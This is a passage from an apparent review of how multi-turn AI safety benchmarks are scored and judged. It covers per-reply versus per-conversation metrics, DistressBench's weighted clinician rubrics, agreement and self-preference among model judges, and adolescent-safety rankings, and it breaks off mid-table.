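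Singh and colleagues also calculate the area under the line that joins the scores, divided by the number of turns. Because 12 turns have only 11 intervals between them, a model that scored 3 on every turn would get 2.75. If the user stopped after six turns, it would get 2.5. The measure makes models that give in quickly, and so end the conversation early, look slightly better than they are.

### How the ceiling comes back

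Suppose each of model E's replies has an independent 1% chance of failing. If an evaluator reports the share of acceptable replies, E will score about 99%, which looks saturated. If the evaluator instead reports the share of 12-reply conversations with no failures, E will score about 88.6% (0.99¹²). A model F that fails half as often would score only half a point higher on replies (99.5%) but about 5.5 points higher on conversations (94.2%).

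Scoring whole conversations widens the gap between E and F, but it also increases the noise, so it doesn't make the models easier to separate statistically. By Miller's sample-size formula, the evaluator would need about 390 conversations with each model to separate them by the share of acceptable replies, and about 400 to separate them by the share of conversations without a failure. The wider gap is easier to notice, however. A reader who ignores gaps of less than a point would consider the models equal on replies, although E spoils almost twice as many conversations. Grading only the last reply would require about 4,700 conversations with each model, because the evaluator discards all the other replies.

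Failures within a conversation are rarely independent, since a model that has agreed to something once will often agree again. If 1% of replies fail in a set of 12-turn conversations, 99% of the conversations are clean when every reply in a bad conversation fails, but only 88% are clean when no conversation contains more than one failure. Converting between the reply failure rate and the share of clean conversations therefore requires the transcripts.

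Escalation tests add another complication because their easy early turns raise the share of acceptable replies. A model that never fails in the first eight turns and fails 10% of the time on each of the last four would give 96.7% acceptable replies, but only 66% of its conversations would be clean. If the designer added 12 more easy turns at the start, the share of acceptable replies would rise to 98.3% without any change in the model, while the share of clean conversations would stay at 66%.

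Under the stricter rule, the judge's mistakes also accumulate over a conversation. If a judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of good replies, and the mistakes were independent, a flawless model would pass 94% of 12-turn conversations and 82% of 40-turn ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies an even stricter rule to jailbreaks. A model that faces n attempts by a simulated attacker passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would pass 90% of the time against ten attempts and 37% against 100, so the evaluator can move the score away from the ceiling by adding attempts. For indirect prompt injections, the card instead reports an average per query, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That leaves almost no room for the next model to score higher.

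### Why OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores are not comparable

For its dynamic tests, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model responded appropriately throughout. On self-harm, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 97.7% on OpenAI's measure and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82% on Anthropic's. The failure rates differ by a factor of about eight, but they aren't directly comparable because one counts messages and the other counts whole conversations.

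Suppose both companies' conversations had 12 replies each. If 2.3% of GPT-5.4's replies failed, anywhere from 72% to 98% of its conversations could be free of failures, depending on how the failures cluster. If 18% of Opus 4.6's conversations contained a failure, anywhere from 82% to 98.5% of its replies could be acceptable. Either model could therefore be ahead on either measure.

Converting the scores to a common unit would not make them comparable, because each company wrote its own scenarios and rubrics and used its own simulated user. Anthropic warns against comparing scores even across its own risk areas, since every test case has a separate rubric and may differ in difficulty.

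Anthropic's rule revealed a weakness that scoring only the last reply would probably have hidden, because a late refusal would have been enough to pass. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.5 in the biology category, where it often gave helpful information in early turns before it detected that the user might mean harm. Anthropic judged the information too general to enable harm directly.

But the rule doesn't explain the whole difference between Anthropic's single-turn and multi-turn scores. On child safety, Opus 4.6 gave harmless replies to 99.95% of single violative requests and handled 96% of conversations appropriately. At a failure rate of 0.05% per reply, a conversation would need about 80 replies to bring the score down to 96%, or about 20 to bring it down to 99%, the top of the margin of error. Unless Anthropic's conversations are that long, they must also be harder than the single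 requests.

A pass-or-fail score can also be too coarse for replies that are neither good nor clearly bad. In a new multi-turn test on election integrity, Anthropic counted borderline responses as well as failed ones, and Claude Opus 5 gave fewer of both than Opus 4.8.

### DistressBench's weighted criteria

Tests of support for people in crisis need a different kind of score, because a model can avoid every harmful statement and still fail to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. The set has 299 single-turn conversations and 419 multi-turn ones, and nearly all the multi-turn ones have three user turns.

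Each conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, which makes 6,901 in total. A clinician gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20 according to its importance in that conversation. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the model's reply meets:

score = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rubric gives 18 points for naming a crisis line, 12 for acknowledging the user's pain and 10 for suggesting a way to calm down. A reply that does everything except name the crisis line scores 22/40, or 55%.

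A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, wrote the first drafts of most rubrics. Clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria, added 1,731 of their own and replaced the weights. The seven categories of criteria came from the drafting prompt, not from the clinicians.

In multi-turn conversations, the user messages are fixed and the tested model writes every reply, but the judges grade only the last reply. The researchers checked 18 conversations with four models and required at least 90% of the user's messages to remain plausible after the model's new replies. In a conversation with three user turns, the second and third messages could each stop making sense, so at exactly 90%, about a fifth of these conversations would have at least one implausible message.

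Three language models judge each criterion, and the majority decides. To choose them, the researchers had three clinicians grade replies from four models on 75 of the tasks, then compared every possible three-judge panel from a pool of 15 models. The winning panel was Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its average kappa with the individual clinicians was 0.732, compared with 0.640 among the clinicians. A majority of three is less noisy than one person, so the higher kappa doesn't mean the panel is more expert than the clinicians.

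The exact choice of panel mattered little. The top panel was only 0.001 ahead of the next best, well within the noise. A panel with three different judges scored the models 4.5 points lower on average but ranked them in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The researchers also found no sign that judges favoured models from their own companies.

### Saturated and unsaturated parts of one benchmark

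Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%. The median model scored 71.4% and the lowest, Llama 4 Maverick, 41.2%. Reference replies that clinicians had edited scored 98.7%, so it is possible to meet nearly all the criteria, although the clinicians could see the rubric and the models could not.

The overall score hides large differences between the seven categories. The table also shows how often two clinicians gave the same verdict on a criterion.

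| Category | Median model | Best model | Clinicians' agreement | Clinicians' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% | 85.9% | 0.206 |
| Harmlessness | 94.5% | 97.0% | 84.4% | 0.387 |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% | 79.7% | 0.457 |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% | 75.1% | 0.332 |
| Practical resources | 70.3% | 86.6% | 89.5% | 0.771 |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% | 80.9% | 0.614 |
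| Disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% | 92.8% | 0.274 |

Models do much better at avoiding bad behaviour than at taking useful action. Rein and colleagues consider harmlessness and not moralising saturated, because the best model scores at most three points above the median on each. A benchmark that measured only these two would closely resemble the old refusal tests. Scores for de-escalation, which means suggesting steps that would reduce the user's distress, still have plenty of room to improve.

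Disclaimers, such as stating that the model is not a clinician, have an even lower median, but this is weaker evidence about care. The drafting prompt put a disclaimer criterion in every first draft, and 22 of the 25 models met between 5% and 11% of them. Removing these criteria raised the models' scores by up to 3.9 points and did not change their ranking.

The kappas for disclaimers and moralising are low mostly because agreement by chance is high when scores are near the floor or ceiling. Clinicians still gave the same verdict on more than 85% of the criteria in both categories.

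Models missed at least one criterion for practical resources in 35.3% of the conversations where they had met every criterion for recognising the crisis. But in a random sample of 200 conversations with such a miss, 94.5% still offered some route to human help, though often a less specific one than the clinician wanted.

Partial credit separates the models well, but it can make them look more thorough than they are. The median model scored 71.4% overall but met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations. Muse Spark 1.2 met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations and second-placed Muse Spark 1.3 did so in 18.3%, although their overall scores were only 3.5 points apart.

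### Bands, long replies and silence

The researchers tested each model against the next one down the ranking. Only 11 of the 24 gaps were statistically significant, so they grouped the models into 12 bands and advised against comparing models within a band. The two largest bands contain seven models each.

This advice is too cautious for models at opposite ends of a band. In one large band, the top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has a 95% confidence interval of 72.5% to 74.7%, and the bottom model, GLM-5, has an interval of 70.0% to 72.3%. The intervals don't overlap, so the data separate these two models. Among seven ranked models, each of the six gaps between neighbours can be too small to detect even when the total gap is easy to detect.

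Length is a more serious problem because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. Within a task, length and score correlated at 0.43. Muse Spark 1.2's median reply was 747 words, more than twice the typical model's 320. When the researchers adjusted for length, the model fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment probably goes too far, because naming a crisis line or helping with a safety plan also takes words. But a person in acute distress may not want to read 747 words, and the original scoring doesn't deduct points for length.

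Rein and colleagues score an empty reply as zero, reasoning that a person in crisis experiences silence as abandonment. A test that rewards refusals would count the same reply as a pass. Claude Fable 5 returned nothing in 7.5% of attempts, probably because of a filter somewhere in the service the researchers used to access it. The empty replies occurred in 34.2% of conversations with an escalation pattern but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

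Counting silence this way can also change which model ranks higher. Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% overall and Fable 5 scored 69.4%. On the tasks that both answered, Fable 5 scored higher, at 74.9% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 did better overall because it answered more often.

### Crediting earlier replies

Rein and colleagues justify the last-reply rule by arguing that what a model did in an abandoned earlier turn does not help the user. This is not very convincing, since a real user reads the earlier replies too. If a model gives the number of a crisis line in its second reply, the number is still on the screen during the third. In 21% of the sampled multi-turn conversations that missed a resource criterion, the model had offered a way to get help earlier but left it out of the last reply.

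The researchers compared the rule with a more generous one, which credits a criterion if the model meets it at any turn, except for harmlessness, which the model must maintain throughout. They used 41 multi-turn tasks from the clinicians' set, with 1,500 criterion verdicts. The more generous rule changed 202 verdicts, 193 of them from "not met" to "met". The judges' kappa with the clinicians' majority fell from 0.810 to 0.612, and raw agreement from 91.2% to 83.2%. For recognising distress, kappa fell from 0.644 to 0.311, perhaps because models tend to name the problem early and then move on.

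This comparison shows that the judges applied the last-reply rule correctly, but it doesn't test whether the rule is right. The researchers explain that they had told the clinicians to grade the last reply, so the clinicians' labels already followed the rule.

The choice may also affect the benchmark's main comparison between short and long conversations. Models scored 74.2% on single-turn tasks and 68.5% on multi-turn ones. In the 41 tasks, the generous rule raised the share of criteria met by about 12 percentage points, twice that gap. The two figures come from different samples and only one uses the weights, so they don't prove the gap would vanish. But a single-turn reply has to contain everything, while the third reply in a conversation loses marks for not repeating what came before. Rein and colleagues do not claim that models get worse as a conversation continues, and they mention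 harder tasks and more demanding rubrics as other possible causes of the lower multi-turn score.

### The withdrawn turn-by-turn labels

The researchers had also tried to measure deterioration directly by asking the same three clinicians to rate 492 individual replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and to decide whether they would send each one. The clinicians' agreement was almost no better than chance, with a kappa of about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for sending. Kappa was about 0.64 for the last-reply rubrics in the same conversations. The researchers withdrew the analysis of individual replies.

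The clinicians were equally qualified for both tasks, so the difference probably lies in the questions. A rubric criterion might be whether the reply names a particular crisis line. In the turn-by-turn task, clinicians had to give an overall judgement of one message, with the earlier conversation as context. One clinician might refuse to send a kind but vague reply, while another might consider it harmless as an opening message and expect practical advice to follow. The researchers plan to add worked examples for each rating and a procedure for settling disagreements.

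The rubric results support this explanation. Clinicians agreed most about disclaimers and practical resources, where they only had to look for specific content. They agreed least about recognising distress, where the instructions didn't specify whether a reply had to name the distress or could simply act on it.

The small number of bad replies may have lowered kappa here too, so the clinicians may have agreed more often than 0.03 suggests. Even so, they did not label the same replies as bad, so the labels could not show where a conversation went wrong.

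The failure matters beyond DistressBench because the share of acceptable replies, the first failing turn and the slope all require a verdict on every turn. Narrower questions might work better than "safe or unsafe". For example, CoMPASS uses model judges to assess seven specific signals, though it has no comparable check by clinicians.

The same ratings are the closest evidence that a high DistressBench score means good care. On average, replies that a clinician would send met 66.5% of the criteria by that clinician's own grading, compared with 58.2% for replies the clinician would not send. This is weak support because clinicians agreed so little about which replies to send. Rein and colleagues advise reading the score as criteria met, not as the quality of care.

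### Forty-turn conversations

Three user turns are too few to show how a model behaves under sustained pressure. DistressBench therefore has a separate annex of 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, in which human red-teamers tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite misbehave. Eighteen of the 20 contained at least one violation. The most common violation, found in 15 conversations, was going along with a user in crisis instead of intervening.

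The red-teamers labelled whole conversations, so the labels don't show when the model first failed or how often. If each reply failed independently, a failure rate of 5.6% per reply would produce a violation in 90% of 40-reply conversations. The annex also covers only one model, and its label would be a poor way to compare others under the same pressure. A model that failed on 10% of its replies would have a violation in 98.5% of conversations, so the label would barely distinguish it from one that failed on 20%.

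## Whether judges of conversations agree

Every method of scoring a conversation relies on a judge's verdicts, and a transcript is harder to judge than a single reply. It is longer, so a judge may overlook one bad reply among many good ones. Whether a reply is good can also depend on what came before it. "That sounds like a good plan" is harmless if the user plans to phone a friend, but harmful if the user plans to stop seeing friends.

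It can also be hard to decide which replies are at fault. A model might agree with a deluded user slightly more in each of six replies, none of which a judge would fail on its own. One judge may fail only the last reply, another may fail all six, and a third, judging each reply separately, may pass the whole conversation.

Some criteria also need a baseline for ordinary help. Suppose a rubric asks whether the model validates a user's dependence on it, and the user asks which of two sofas to buy. A model that picks one has made a decision for the user, but a helpful shop assistant would do the same. Judges who score such help differently will disagree about conversations that contain it.

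### Two judges of the same 800 conversations

This kind of disagreement affected CoMPASS, which tests whether models encourage users to become attached to them. Singh and colleagues had both Claude Sonnet 4, their primary judge, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 score all 800 transcripts. The rank correlation between the judges' scores for whole conversations was 0.80, above the minimum of 0.6 the researchers had set in advance. But when calculated separately for each tested model, the correlation averaged only 0.47, and ranged from 0.17 for GPT-5-nano to 0.82 for Gemini 3 Flash.

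Range restriction explains most of the gap. Suppose each judge's score is the conversation's true score plus an independent error. The correlation between two judges with equally large errors is then

r = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true scores and E is the variance of the errors. Let the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, r is 0.16 / 0.20, or 0.8. If they have a standard deviation of 0.1, r is 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2. The judges are equally accurate in both cases.

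The CoMPASS results follow this pattern. Across the eight models, the correlation between the judges' scores closely tracked the spread of each model's scores. The judges differed by only 0.56 points on average for the two Claude models, less than for any other model, yet the correlations were below 0.3 because those models behaved much the same in every conversation. For Gemini 3 Flash, the judges differed more, by 0.74 points, but the correlation was 0.82.

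The lower figure still matters because the researchers measure the effect of pressure by comparing conversations with the same model, and the judges often disagreed about which of those conversations were worse. The pooled 0.80 mainly reflects the judges' ability to tell a Grok model from a Claude model.

They also used the scale very differently:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns scored 0 | 52.4% | 8.9% |
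| Average score over all turns | 0.600 | 1.259 |
| Average score in the control | 0.289 | 1.207 |
| Highest model average divided by lowest | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Models that scored significantly higher under combined pressure | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Significant increases under a single kind of pressure | 22 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

The last row covers 24 planned comparisons, one for each combination of model and kind of pressure. The verdict depended on the judge in 10 of them, and each time the effect was significant with Claude Sonnet 4's scores but not with GPT-5.2's. In seven comparisons, pressure appeared to make the model worse according to one judge and better according to the other. But the researchers tested only whether pressure made behaviour worse, so GPT-5.2's scores don't establish that it improved any model's behaviour.

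GPT-5.2 raised the control scores most, by 0.92 points, compared with 0.80 at most for any of the combined scores over all conversations. This changed the difference between pressure and control, which adding the same amount to every score would not have done. Such a change can reverse a result. Suppose a model gives four replies of ordinary help in the control. Under pressure, it sets a boundary in three replies and is mildly encouraging in the fourth. Two judges both score the replies under pressure as 0, 0, 0 and 2, an average of 0.5, but one scores ordinary help as 0 and the other scores it as 1. Pressure then raises the first judge's average from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the second's from 1 to 0.5.

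Singh and colleagues think the probable cause is a clause in the rubric under which judges score routine sympathy for a distressed user as 1. The clause was meant for the three dependency signals, but GPT-5.2 seems to have applied the same baseline to all seven. The scale may be as much a cause. It defines 0 as maintaining a boundary and 1 as neutral, and a reply that explains a homework problem does nothing to maintain a boundary, so GPT-5.2's reading is arguably the more literal one.

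The researchers also tried a narrower version of the clause. The rank correlation for dependency hardly changed, from 0.808 to 0.796, while the one for anthropomorphism fell from 0.550 to 0.521. But rank correlation doesn't reflect how judges use the scale, so it was a poor test of whether the new wording solved this problem. It would be more direct to state the score for an ordinary reply in the rubric, with examples, or to add a separate label for replies that had no boundary to set.

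The order of the models is much more reliable. The two judges' rankings of the eight models had a correlation of 0.98, which means they differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair. Because the other judge, GPT-5.2, is an OpenAI model, favouritism by the Claude judge is unlikely to explain why the Claude models did best. The sevenfold ratio between the best and worst models' scores is less reliable, because it depends on where the scale starts. Adding about half a point to every score would reduce the ratio from 7.1 to 2.4 without changing the differences between models.

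A high rank correlation between two judges means that they put conversations in a similar order. This isn't enough to show that a judge is reliable, because the measured effect of pressure also depends on how far apart the scores are. Comparing the judges also doesn't show which one is right, and Singh and colleagues say that people still need to score a sample of the transcripts with the same rubric.

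### Whether yes-or-no criteria solve the problem

Judges can agree much more closely. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's final reply in a Chinese conversation of 12 to 76 turns takes account of what the user said earlier. In one task, the user mentions owning a cat and more than 40 turns later asks for flower recommendations. A reply that suggests lilies, which are poisonous to cats, fails.

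A program checks one of the benchmark's six task types. For the other five, three models from different companies each answer yes or no to one criterion at a time, with notes on borderline cases. Over 77,481 checks, pairs of judges agreed 94.1% of the time, and kappa was 0.835. In CoMPASS, by contrast, the two judges must have given different scores on at least 43.5% of turns, because the share of turns they scored 0 differed by 43.5 percentage points. GPT-5.2 was a judge in both studies, so the difference is unlikely to be due to a generally poor judge.

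Raw agreement and kappa together imply that only about three-quarters of the checks had the more common answer, so these tasks produced plenty of both passes and failures. Near a ceiling, the same raw agreement would have given a much lower kappa.

Itemised criteria are only one of several differences between the studies. The Hy-MultiTurn judges graded just the last reply, and the researchers fixed the correct answer for each criterion before adding distracting turns. No such answer key exists for whether a chatbot has become too affectionate. The researchers also removed tasks with ambiguous answers or unreliable scoring.

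A more direct way to test the criteria is to keep the conversations the same and change only the rubric. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with three-turn emotional-support conversations. When they rewrote the rubric so that judges had something to count, the spread between strong judges' scores fell by 85%, with exact agreement in 19 of 20 cases. A weak judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, hardly improved. This is good evidence that vague criteria cause part of the disagreement, although 20 cases are few and the paper is a company preprint.

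Counting features of a reply may also miss what matters. Judges will readily agree on how many pieces of advice a reply contains, but a lonely user may welcome one suggestion and resent another. Yes-or-no criteria do not guarantee agreement. Clinicians applying two such criteria in DistressBench agreed well on whether a reply included practical resources but poorly on whether it recognised the user's distress.

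Raters can agree on broad ratings when the task is clear. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (Negi, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026), 12 people rated 37 whole conversations with a car's voice assistant on four qualities, such as whether it respected the driver's constraints. They used a three-point scale for each quality and had detailed guidelines with worked examples. The average kappa was 0.65 between two people and 0.68 between the best model judges and the people.

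Those figures give partial credit for near misses, so they aren't directly comparable with Hy-MultiTurn's. They still suggest that a shared understanding of success matters at least as much to agreement as the rubric's format. For example, a driver who asked to avoid toll roads either got such a route or didn't. Negi and colleagues' judge also labels failures turn by turn, but the human raters assessed only whole conversations and whether the assistant had completed each task, so their ratings don't validate those labels.

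### Whether judges find the flawed turn

Agreement doesn't show that judges are right, since they may all make the same mistake. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a test with known answers. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same document, such as a research paper or a company's annual report. GPT-5.5 wrote both conversations and put a single flaw in one turn of one of them. In that turn the assistant might contradict itself, forget an instruction or refuse a question it could have answered. The judge has to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and gets credit only if all three are correct.

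The researchers tested 21 judges and report Elo ratings, as in chess, in which a judge "wins" against a pair by answering it correctly. Judges and pairs share one scale, so the ratings can be converted into a chance of success:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((pair's rating − judge's rating) / 400))

The table applies this to three judges and two levels of difficulty. The easier pair has the median rating for an invented answer or an unnecessary refusal. The harder pair has the median rating for conversations in which the assistant guesses what an ambiguous question means when it should have asked.

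| Judge (rating) | Easier pair (849) | Harder pair (1525) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (1959) | 99.8% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (1510) | 98% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b (762) | 38% | 1% |

These are predictions from the ratings, and they exclude pairs that every judge got right or every judge got wrong. But they show that a judge can be almost perfect on one kind of flaw and unreliable on another. The flaw that is harder to spot is an omission, and the assistant's answer may look good to a judge who doesn't notice that the question was ambiguous.

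The weakest judges also tended to call every flaw "evasion", and the lowest-ranked one overused that label by 41.6 percentage points. An evaluator who relied on such a judge would misjudge how a model fails, even if the number of failures was about right. Better instructions may not help. Tang and colleagues tried four new prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, including worked reasoning and explicit decision rules, but none made it as accurate as Opus 4.6 was with the original prompt. A clearer rubric also did little to improve Huang and colleagues' weak judge.

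Some of the hardest pairs may have no clear answer. The researchers checked 120 pairs by hand and found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels, mostly among those rated most difficult. They therefore removed the hardest 5% from the published test. This makes the ranking of judges fairer but removes the sort of borderline case that behavioural tests often contain.

RankJudge is easier than grading an escalation test in two other ways. The flaw is in a single turn, whereas a model that drifts may go slightly wrong in many. The judge can also compare a flawed conversation with a good one, while most behavioural tests present one transcript at a time. When Tang and colleagues had judges score conversations separately from 1 to 10, the best judge scored the good conversations over 4 points higher than the flawed ones on average, while the three weakest judges scored them less than 1 point higher. The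 judges' ranking also differed between the two methods, with a correlation of 0.81, so a judge that compares transcripts well may be less suited to grading them singly.

### Judges that favour their own model

GPT-5.5 ranked second of the 21 judges on the conversations it had written. On a smaller set written by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order. Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but the same model wrote both conversations in every pair, so a liking for its own style wouldn't help it choose between them. A more likely explanation is that a model recognises a flaw more easily when its idea of that flaw matches the writer's.

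Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference more directly. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, each played the doctor in 200 consultations with a simulated patient. Each model then ranked all eight versions of every consultation without knowing which model wrote which. For each version, the researchers took the average rank from the seven other judges and subtracted the rank from the judge that wrote it. A positive result means the judge placed its own work higher than the others did.

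Self-preference bias was 0.57 places when judges saw two messages, 0.53 with four, 0.62 with six and 0.61 with eight. These differences were within the noise (p = 0.17), so there is no clear sign that the bias grows as a conversation gets longer. But eight messages contain only four replies from the doctor, so this is weak evidence about a 40-turn conversation. Although the average was steady, GPT-5.6 Sol's bias rose from 0.77 to 1.20 between two messages and eight, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 1.05 to 0.65.

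On 620 single medical questions, the average bias was larger, at 1.22 places. The tasks were different and a separate model wrote the patient's half of every consultation, so the comparison doesn't show that conversations make judges fairer.

A ceiling also affects comparisons between judges. On the single questions, Claude Opus 5's bias towards its own answers was 0.97, less than half that of either OpenAI judge. But the other judges already ranked those answers about second on average, so the largest possible bias was about 1.01. Opus 5 ranked its own answers almost as favourably as possible, and the measure can't show whether it would have favoured weaker answers just as strongly.

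Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent self-preference. Revealing them on 200 of the questions reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the rubric also made little difference. Judges may be responding to a familiar style or to shared ideas about what makes a good answer. A judge could in principle be right about merits in its own answers that the others miss, but this would have to be true of all eight judges. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't yet show which judge's rankings are closest to expert opinion.

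Reply length affected the rankings more than which model wrote the replies. In the consultations with six or eight messages, replies twice as long ranked about three places higher, even after controlling for the model.

Ye and colleagues found much less self-preference on Hy-MultiTurn. Judges gave models from their own family an extra 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). This may be because specific questions with fixed answers leave less room for subjective judgement. But Ansari and colleagues cite a finding by Pombal and others that self-preference persists even with objective yes-or-no criteria, so itemising a rubric may not eliminate it.

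### Flagged transcripts and confirmed failures

Even an impartial judge will raise false alarms when it searches long transcripts for any breach of a rule. An audit of Claude models against Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, flagged 74 transcripts for Claude Sonnet 4, of which a second review confirmed 30. It flagged 20 for the newer Sonnet 4.6, of which the review confirmed 4. False alarms made up 59% of the flagged transcripts for the older model and 80% for the newer one.

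A rise like this is to be expected as a model improves, because real failures become rarer while the judge keeps making mistakes. With so few transcripts, however, the difference between the two shares could be due to chance. If the two audits were the same size, the number of false alarms also fell, from 44 to 16, which a constant false-alarm rate would not explain. Perhaps the older model more often came close to breaking the rules, and the judge flagged many of those near misses.

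The second review also changes the size of the apparent improvement. Again assuming equal audits, the flags suggest that Sonnet 4.6 breached the constitution about a quarter as often as Sonnet 4, while the confirmed cases suggest less than a seventh as often. The second estimate rests on four transcripts, and if the reviewer had confirmed two more, it would have been a fifth.

A model also did the second review, so a "confirmed" failure is one on which two model judgements agreed. A lenient reviewer would dismiss real breaches, and one with the same blind spots as the first judge would confirm its mistakes. Rechecking flagged transcripts also can't reveal failures the first judge missed. To estimate how many there are, people would have to read a random sample of the transcripts it passed.

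### What evaluators can do about unreliable judges

The most common remedy is to use a panel of judges and take the majority verdict. If three judges each err on 5% of yes-or-no verdicts and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If they all err on the same replies, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, as often as a single judge.

Huang and colleagues' results show why a panel of judges should use different models. On their measure, the noise was 0.095 when the same judge scored the same conversations twice and 1.439 between judges, about 15 times as much. Rerunning a judge is a poor check on its reliability, because a judge that repeats its own scores almost perfectly may still disagree with every other judge.

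Their panel also shows the limits of agreement. The five judges had correlations of between 0.47 and 0.63 individually and about 0.84 as a panel. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k judges whose scores correlate at r:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With five judges and an r of 0.5, R is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83. Averaging alone would produce roughly the higher figure, even if no judge understood the conversations any better. On a separate set of human support conversations, the correlation with people's ratings was only about 0.40, and it fell to less than half that after full correction for tied ratings.

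Panels reduce self-preference, but on a panel of three, a judge from the tested model's family still contributes a third of the score. Leaving that judge out can bias comparisons between models if some judges are more lenient than others. On Hy-MultiTurn, Qwen 3.6 gave scores 3 to 4 percentage points higher than the other two judges did. Removing it only when the panel grades Qwen models would lower their scores by about 1.2 points relative to other models' scores, three times the self-preference that Ye and colleagues estimated. Using the same panel for every model, or adjusting for leniency before removing a judge, is fairer.

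Of these remedies, only calibration against human labels can detect a mistake shared by all the judges, and it requires human raters who agree reasonably well with each other. Huang and colleagues argue that human ratings of emotional support are too inconsistent to serve as a standard, with a correlation of about 0.45 at best, and they rely on agreement between judges and other internal checks. Their concern is reasonable, but DistressBench's clinicians agreed far better on narrow questions than on broad ones, so low agreement is a reason to improve the questions before giving up on human raters.

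The calibration sample also has to resemble the test. Negi and colleagues compared six candidate judges on 37 conversations and used GPT-5-mini, one of the top two. They report its accuracy on those same conversations, which probably overstates it slightly. Its accuracy on conversations about navigation also doesn't show how well it would judge conversations with a user in crisis. On a nearly saturated test, a small sample may contain no failures, so the evaluator should include extra suspected failures along with a random sample of passes.

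Using a fixed version of the judge prevents evaluators from mistaking a change in the judge for a change in the tested models. Singh and colleagues recorded the exact dated version of Claude Sonnet 4 that they used. This is sensible because a newer judge isn't always better, as Opus 4.7's results on RankJudge show. But a fixed judge keeps making the same mistakes, and its developer may withdraw it. Evaluators who keep the transcripts can have both the old and new judges score them before switching, to measure how much the change of judge alone affects the results.

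Stored transcripts also make it easy to publish results under each judge, since nobody has to run the conversations again. CoMPASS reports its two judges' results separately. An average would have given a control score of about 0.75, which matches neither judge's reading of the rubric, and would have hidden their disagreement about ordinary replies. The separate results show that the models rank in the same order under both judges, but that many of the measured effects of pressure depend on which judge is used. Two judges are still a small sample, and a third might disagree with both.

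Bands represent leaderboard results more accurately than exact ranks do. GPT-5.5 leads Hy-MultiTurn with 77.2%, followed by Grok 4.5 with 75.8%, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.60). DistressBench's bands allow for this kind of sampling error, but a band should also be wide enough to cover disagreement between judges. The top seven models on Hy-MultiTurn are within 6.4 points of one another, while the three judges' scores for one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, differed by up to 8.7 points. The ranking stayed stable across judges because they differed in similar ways on most models. But a reader who compared one model's score from a lenient judge with another model's score from a strict judge could easily put the two models in the wrong order.

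## What multi-turn tests show that single-turn tests do not

Multi-turn tests are worth the extra work only if they reveal something about a model that single-turn tests can't. The better evidence of this would be that models rank differently on the two kinds of test, or that the same model behaves differently when it gets the same task in a conversation instead of a single message. A lower score on a multi-turn test doesn't prove it, because a test can be harder without measuring anything new.

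### Models that change places

Wang, Liu and colleagues built QH-Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark from September 2026, to test whether chat models respond safely to adolescents (*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, 2026). The single-turn part has 715 items, five for each of 143 risky situations in areas such as school, health, money and personal safety. The multi-turn part has 100 fixed conversations with four user messages each, which combine ten areas of risk with ten ways in which a risk can depend on earlier turns. In one conversation, a teenager sends gifts to a livestreamer to climb a fan leaderboard. The teenager mentions borrowing from a classmate and secretly using family money in the third message, and in the fourth says only that they want to send more gifts tonight.

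GPT-5.5 drafted the items for both parts and the researchers reviewed them. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each single reply and each whole conversation from −2 (clearly helps with something dangerous) to +2 (safe and helpful). The researchers tested 13 open-weight models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the two parts was 0.732. Four of the models show how far the order changed:

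| Model | Single-turn score (95% interval) | Rank | Multi-turn score (95% interval) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1.14 (1.05 to 1.22) | 1 | 0.65 (0.38 to 0.91) | joint 3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.71 (0.61 to 0.80) | 3 | −0.22 (−0.50 to 0.07) | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 (0.59 to 0.80) | 4 | 0.77 (0.50 to 1.03) | 2 |
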